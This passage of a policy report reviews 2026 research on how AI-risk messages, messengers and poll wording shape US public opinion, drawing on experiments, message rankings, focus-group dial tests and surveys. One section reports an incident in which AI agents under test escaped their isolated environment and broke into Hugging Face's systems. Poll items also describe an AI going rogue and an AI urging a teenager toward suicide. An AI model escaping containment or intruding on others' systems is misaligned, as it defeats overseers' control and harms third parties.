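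The president's position mattered more to Republicans who wanted new rules. They defeated the moratorium while Trump was publicly neutral, but Fiefia's bill died after the White House intervened. Democratic states also came under pressure. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado businesses had also complained about that law, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

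The new Democratic majorities will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican members of the House. Trahan can probably get a stricter FRONTIER Act through the House without Obernolte, but she would then have to win over the Republican senators without a Republican co-author.

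## AI risk: tests of messages and messengers

The campaign networks that fought over AI in the 2026 elections had little research to guide what they told voters. A few randomised experiments measure how warnings about AI change people's opinions. Much of the other evidence comes from polls, message rankings and focus groups, often run by organisations that want stronger regulation.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

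Some critics argue that warnings about AI wiping out humanity are speculative and draw attention away from the harm AI already causes through biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornographic images. They say this distraction suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such warnings distract from present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

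Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

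Headlines about extinction made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That rise was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

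The table shows how the same extinction headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after the correction.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
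| Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | – | –0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about –0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence about politics, because warnings about extinction could still distract newsrooms and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A committee that spends its hearings on extinction, for example, has less time for biased hiring software. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'",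 but his experiments cannot show whether Congress would take up both.

People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some participants may have rated how strongly they felt about each subject instead of comparing the consequences.

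### Longer warnings and a public talk

A book or long article about AI risk gives a voter much more argument than five headlines. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave Americans packets of articles between January and May 2026 and asked about their views of AI before and after reading them. They analysed 815 responses from people who passed a reading test.

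One study mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. Critics say that this makes people overestimate what the systems can do. According to one version of a packet, nobody fully understood how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to another, nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made no substantial difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on whether AI would replace workers, or on any other subject in the survey.

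Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a packet that warned of catastrophic dangers, to check that reading could change opinions at all. The packet changed their opinions substantially, and they also described AI in more human terms afterwards. Campaigners can probably worry less about whether a text says that AI "thinks" than about what it claims AI will do. But the study tested only one set of warnings, and few voters would read a campaign leaflet as carefully as participants who were paid $16.50 each and checked on their understanding of the articles.

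A before-and-after survey at a Harvard book talk found an even larger change. The event included a talk on AI and existential risk and a two-sided conversation. Attendees' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

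The survey had no control group, and people who go to a talk about extinction are not typical voters. Their median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with 5% in a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, although the researchers' question did not specify unimpeded development. The Harvard result shows that interested people can change their estimates a great deal in one evening, but not that a campaign could have the same effect on people who would never attend such a talk.

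### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its votes for least compelling from its votes for most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 300 votes for most compelling and 200 for least, would score 0.1.

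| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded most favourably |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

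Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme, but their method can only compare messages with one another. One of the six themes would rank last even if all of them persuaded people. Everyone in the study received a message, so the ranking cannot show whether the extinction messages raised concern, lowered it or had no effect. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which had a control group, suggest that such messages raise concern slightly.

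Messages about weapons ranked above those on inequality or mental health, and they too concern catastrophic risk, because an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could cause mass deaths. They appealed especially to Trump voters, so a campaign that needs Republican support might do better to warn about weapons than about AI escaping control. However, when climate researchers used security framing without a named messenger, it sometimes annoyed sceptics, and nobody has checked whether the same happens with AI.

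It is also uncertain whether the winning theme would get people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may have an advantage here, since both parties value children's safety. All three of these messages also scored about equally well, which suggests that the exact wording matters less.

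### Does fear of death explain the ranking?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. First, reminders of death make people defensive, so they reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

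The first explanation, that reminders of death put people off, fits their own results poorly. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Messages about children should therefore have done badly too, yet they were among the best. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, but that theme outperformed inequality, which does not. People may avoid only thoughts of their own death, which would explain the result for children but not the one for weapons, since weapons threaten respondents too.

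Personal relevance explains more of the results, but not all of them. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but the jobs messages did especially well with people over 65, many of whom have retired, and the messages about children also did well with people without children. These respondents may have been thinking of their relatives, or of the country in general. The study did not test the argument about exponential growth, since none of the six themes was about the speed of progress.

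A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, and someone who doubts that a danger is real has little reason to sign a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological account. They also cite Google searches for "AI suicide", which jumped in August 2025 while searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare. But people search for stories in the news, which that month included Raine's death.

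People take large disasters seriously when a question describes a specific event. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. Fines had 70% support if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide and 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43% if one gave wrong answers to a student's homework questions.

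All four members of the Trippenbach team work for organisations with an interest in campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the ranking supports the strategy they recommend, which is to win public support with everyday harms and use that support to pass rules on safety testing, audits and liability that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

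They admit that such a campaign could stall after minor reforms, such as age limits for chatbots. This danger seems real, since Congress has passed a law against fake intimate images but none on testing advanced models.

### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, the research firm Engagious was testing AI messages with *dial tests*, in which people listening to a script turn a dial to show which passages they like. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in sessions on 28 and 29 July, 13 August and 20 August.

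The July script based its case for worrying about catastrophic risks on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. They then found the future dangers in the script more plausible.

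Listeners may distrust an executive who calls his own product dangerous, even though he seems to be speaking against his interest, which should make him persuasive. They may suspect that he wants to attract investors or win rules that hurt smaller rivals, or wonder why he keeps building something he considers dangerous. Dislike of the executives' politics is a less obvious explanation, because Republicans think better of Musk's companies than Democrats do. Since the script cited all three men together, the sessions could not show whether Musk would have been more persuasive alone.

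Engagious calls the effect of the new account "sizable", but focus groups cannot give an effect size because they lack a randomly assigned control group. Participants may also influence each other when they discuss a message. Engagious used a single script in each round, and the August script changed in other ways too. It openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising. The firm did not publish dial scores or the number of participants, or say who paid for the work. It presented its findings as advice on promoting "safety guardrails", so the client probably favours regulation.

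The sessions can still suggest what to test next. Participants supported the six policies in the script, which included government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign may therefore be able to win support for a safety law without convincing people that extinction is likely. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some conservative men pointed out that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. Liberals were more worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

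Engagious also played participants an optimistic script against regulation and reports that its arguments were weak. Participants did not believe the script's promises about health, food and economic growth. This comparison depends on how well the firm wrote the opposing case, so an advertisement from the industry's own campaign network would be a harder test.

### Trust in AI scientists and other sources

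Scientists are one alternative if technology executives make poor messengers for conservatives. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a nationally representative panel. Respondents rated each group on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable. The surveys shown here each had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents.

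| Average rating | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all 13 qualities | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

People rated AI scientists as nearly as competent as scientists in general but much less trustworthy. Walter and colleagues emphasise the worry about unintended consequences, which had the lowest score, but the gap between the two groups was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59 points) than for unintended consequences (0.52).

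Liberals and conservatives hold similar views of AI scientists, which gives these scientists an advantage as messengers. Ideology explained only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans since the last of these surveys, in February 2025, so the ideological gap in opinions of AI scientists may have changed.

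"AI scientists" is also a vague term. One respondent might picture a university professor and another an engineer at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's survey from autumn 2025 separated the two. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. University researchers can lead this list even if people trust AI scientists less than other scientists, because people may trust the other groups on the list even less.

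One in five adults trusted nobody on AI safety. The share was 29% among conservatives, 31% among Republican women and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so many of those most open to a warning trusted nobody to deliver it. People got most of their information about AI from social media and traditional news, where they may not encounter university researchers.

Republicans have much less trust than Democrats in the European Union to regulate AI, so international bodies would be risky messengers for a Republican audience. A high national trust ranking can hide this kind of partisan split. Trust ratings are also poor predictors of which messengers persuade people, as the solar geoengineering experiment showed.

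### The pope's words without his name

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans that looks like a test of messengers. Voters were more likely to agree with a statement by Pope Leo XIV than with statements by Senator Josh Hawley, OpenAI's Sam Altman, the White House adviser David Sacks or the investor Marc Andreessen.

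| Speaker | Point of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms workers and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

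But Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names before showing people the statements, so the survey didn't measure whether Americans trust the pope more than a senator or an investor. The Institute for Family Studies' shorter summary of the survey, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, names the speakers but doesn't mention that respondents didn't see the names. A reader could easily mistake the result for a ranking of messengers.

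The survey is informative but uneven as a comparison of messages. The pope asked engineers to behave morally, which even someone who wants faster AI development can support. Hawley made a disputed claim about who gains from AI, and Sacks asked for a particular policy. People who favour strict regulation could agree with both the pope and Altman, since they can hope for scientific progress and still want safety rules. The low agreement with Andreessen's statement suggests that extravagant praise for AI is unpopular, but the share who disagreed, 31%, was almost the same as the share who agreed.

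Researchers could cheaply turn this into a test of messengers by showing half the respondents each statement with the speaker's name and half without it. For the pope, they could also compare Catholics with other respondents.

### How poll wording raises agreement

Campaigners often cite polls in which more than 80% of Americans support controls on AI. Results from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, show how much such figures depend on wording. For some questions, people agreed or disagreed with a statement. For others, they read a description of a proposal with arguments from supporters and critics, or chose between two policies. The figures in the table come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

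| Proposal | Type of question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "off switch" for the most powerful systems | Statement | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Statement | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Companies must test powerful systems before release | Arguments from both sides | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Government experts test advanced models | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 56% | 65% |
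| Shared safety standards with other countries | Arguments from both sides | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Choice between a ban and no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Choice between a ban and safety rules | 21% | 26% | 18% |

Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of the three agree-or-disagree statements. The one about Congress stated that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", then asked for agreement that Congress should address it. Respondents who doubted the risk but liked congressional oversight had no accurate answer. None of the statements mentioned a cost, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. When the question included criticism, support for proposals ranged from 55% to 71%. The two types of question covered different policies, which may explain part of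 the difference.

The questions about a ban give cleaner evidence, because the description of the ban was almost identical both times. Voters' support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory safety rules, so a campaigner and an opponent could each report an accurate figure that favoured their side. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests that the 63% were mostly rejecting the absence of rules. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with AI safety rules.

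Wording also changes the partisan gap. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support making companies test their systems, but Democrats were 17 points more likely to choose a ban over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the survey was 11 points, on export controls, but its published figures show wider gaps on the ban and on banning data centres.

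Democrats may also have reacted to who would do the testing. Their support was 72% when companies would run the tests and 56% when government experts would. The question about government experts began by describing the federal government's existing work with AI companies, which may have reminded Democrats that Trump was in charge. The two questions also differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

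Polls can also include the industry's main argument, that rules would help China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. This suggests that hearing the China argument once does not overturn support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute included a similar argument in its question on international standards, which got less Republican support than any other proposal that the survey presented with arguments from both sides. However, Republicans may have disliked the international agreement itself. A randomised experiment could separate these two explanations by showing the China argument to only half the respondents.

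### The party-label experiment that is still missing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly attributed the same warning about AI to Republican and Democratic politicians, though several studies come close. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other voters to want controls on what AI systems produce. These preferences matched their leaders' positions, but the survey could not show that the leaders had influenced them.

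Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment randomised the party label, so each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district. Respondents learned one position the candidate held, such as making AI companies liable for harm to children or limiting state AI laws. They then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

Both Trump and Harris voters responded well to candidates who supported liability for harm to children. Republican-aligned voters in Michigan and Louisiana were especially likely to turn against candidates who wanted to limit state laws, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral. These results suggest that a Republican politician can support some AI rules without losing Republican voters. But Toscano and Stone measured only how a position affects support for a candidate, so their results don't show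 whether a candidate's party changes what voters think of the position.

The AI Policy Institute also named real politicians, describing a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies as the work of Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat. The bill was supported by 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats. Every respondent saw both names, so there is no way to tell whether the names affected support.

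In August 2026, the economist Siyu Wang registered a trial that could show whether people's sense of identity shapes their response to AI. According to Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants first say what consequences they expect from AI. Some then think about their economic identity, others think about their cultural identity, and a third group does neither. Finally, everyone divides $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. No politician delivers a message, so this trial will not test politicians as messengers either.

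The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would suit the missing experiment well, because it has a sponsor from each party. Researchers could accurately call it Hawley's bill, Blumenthal's bill or a joint bill without deceiving anyone. A good design would have six groups:

- three that read a warning about losing control of AI and a summary of the bill, attributed to Hawley, to Blumenthal or to both;
- one that reads the same text attributed to a university AI researcher;
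- one that reads it with no named source;
- one that reads about something else.

Afterwards, participants would rate the risk, their support for the bill and their trust in the messenger. To measure action as well as opinion, the researchers could also offer to send a message to each participant's senator. They could interview participants again a month later.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Wang calculates that 600 people in three experimental groups could detect an effect that differs between two identity groups by 0.56 standard deviations. Most messages have much smaller effects. To detect an effect that differs between Republicans and Democrats by 0.2 standard deviations with the same reliability, researchers would need 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 784 people from each party in every experimental group. Six groups would require about 9,400 participants, slightly fewer than Hoes and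 Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together.

A seventh group could read Hawley's version and also learn that the White House opposes the bill. Support among Republicans in that group would help show whether a Republican sponsor can still persuade his party's voters when the president disagrees with him, as happened to Doug Fiefia in Utah.
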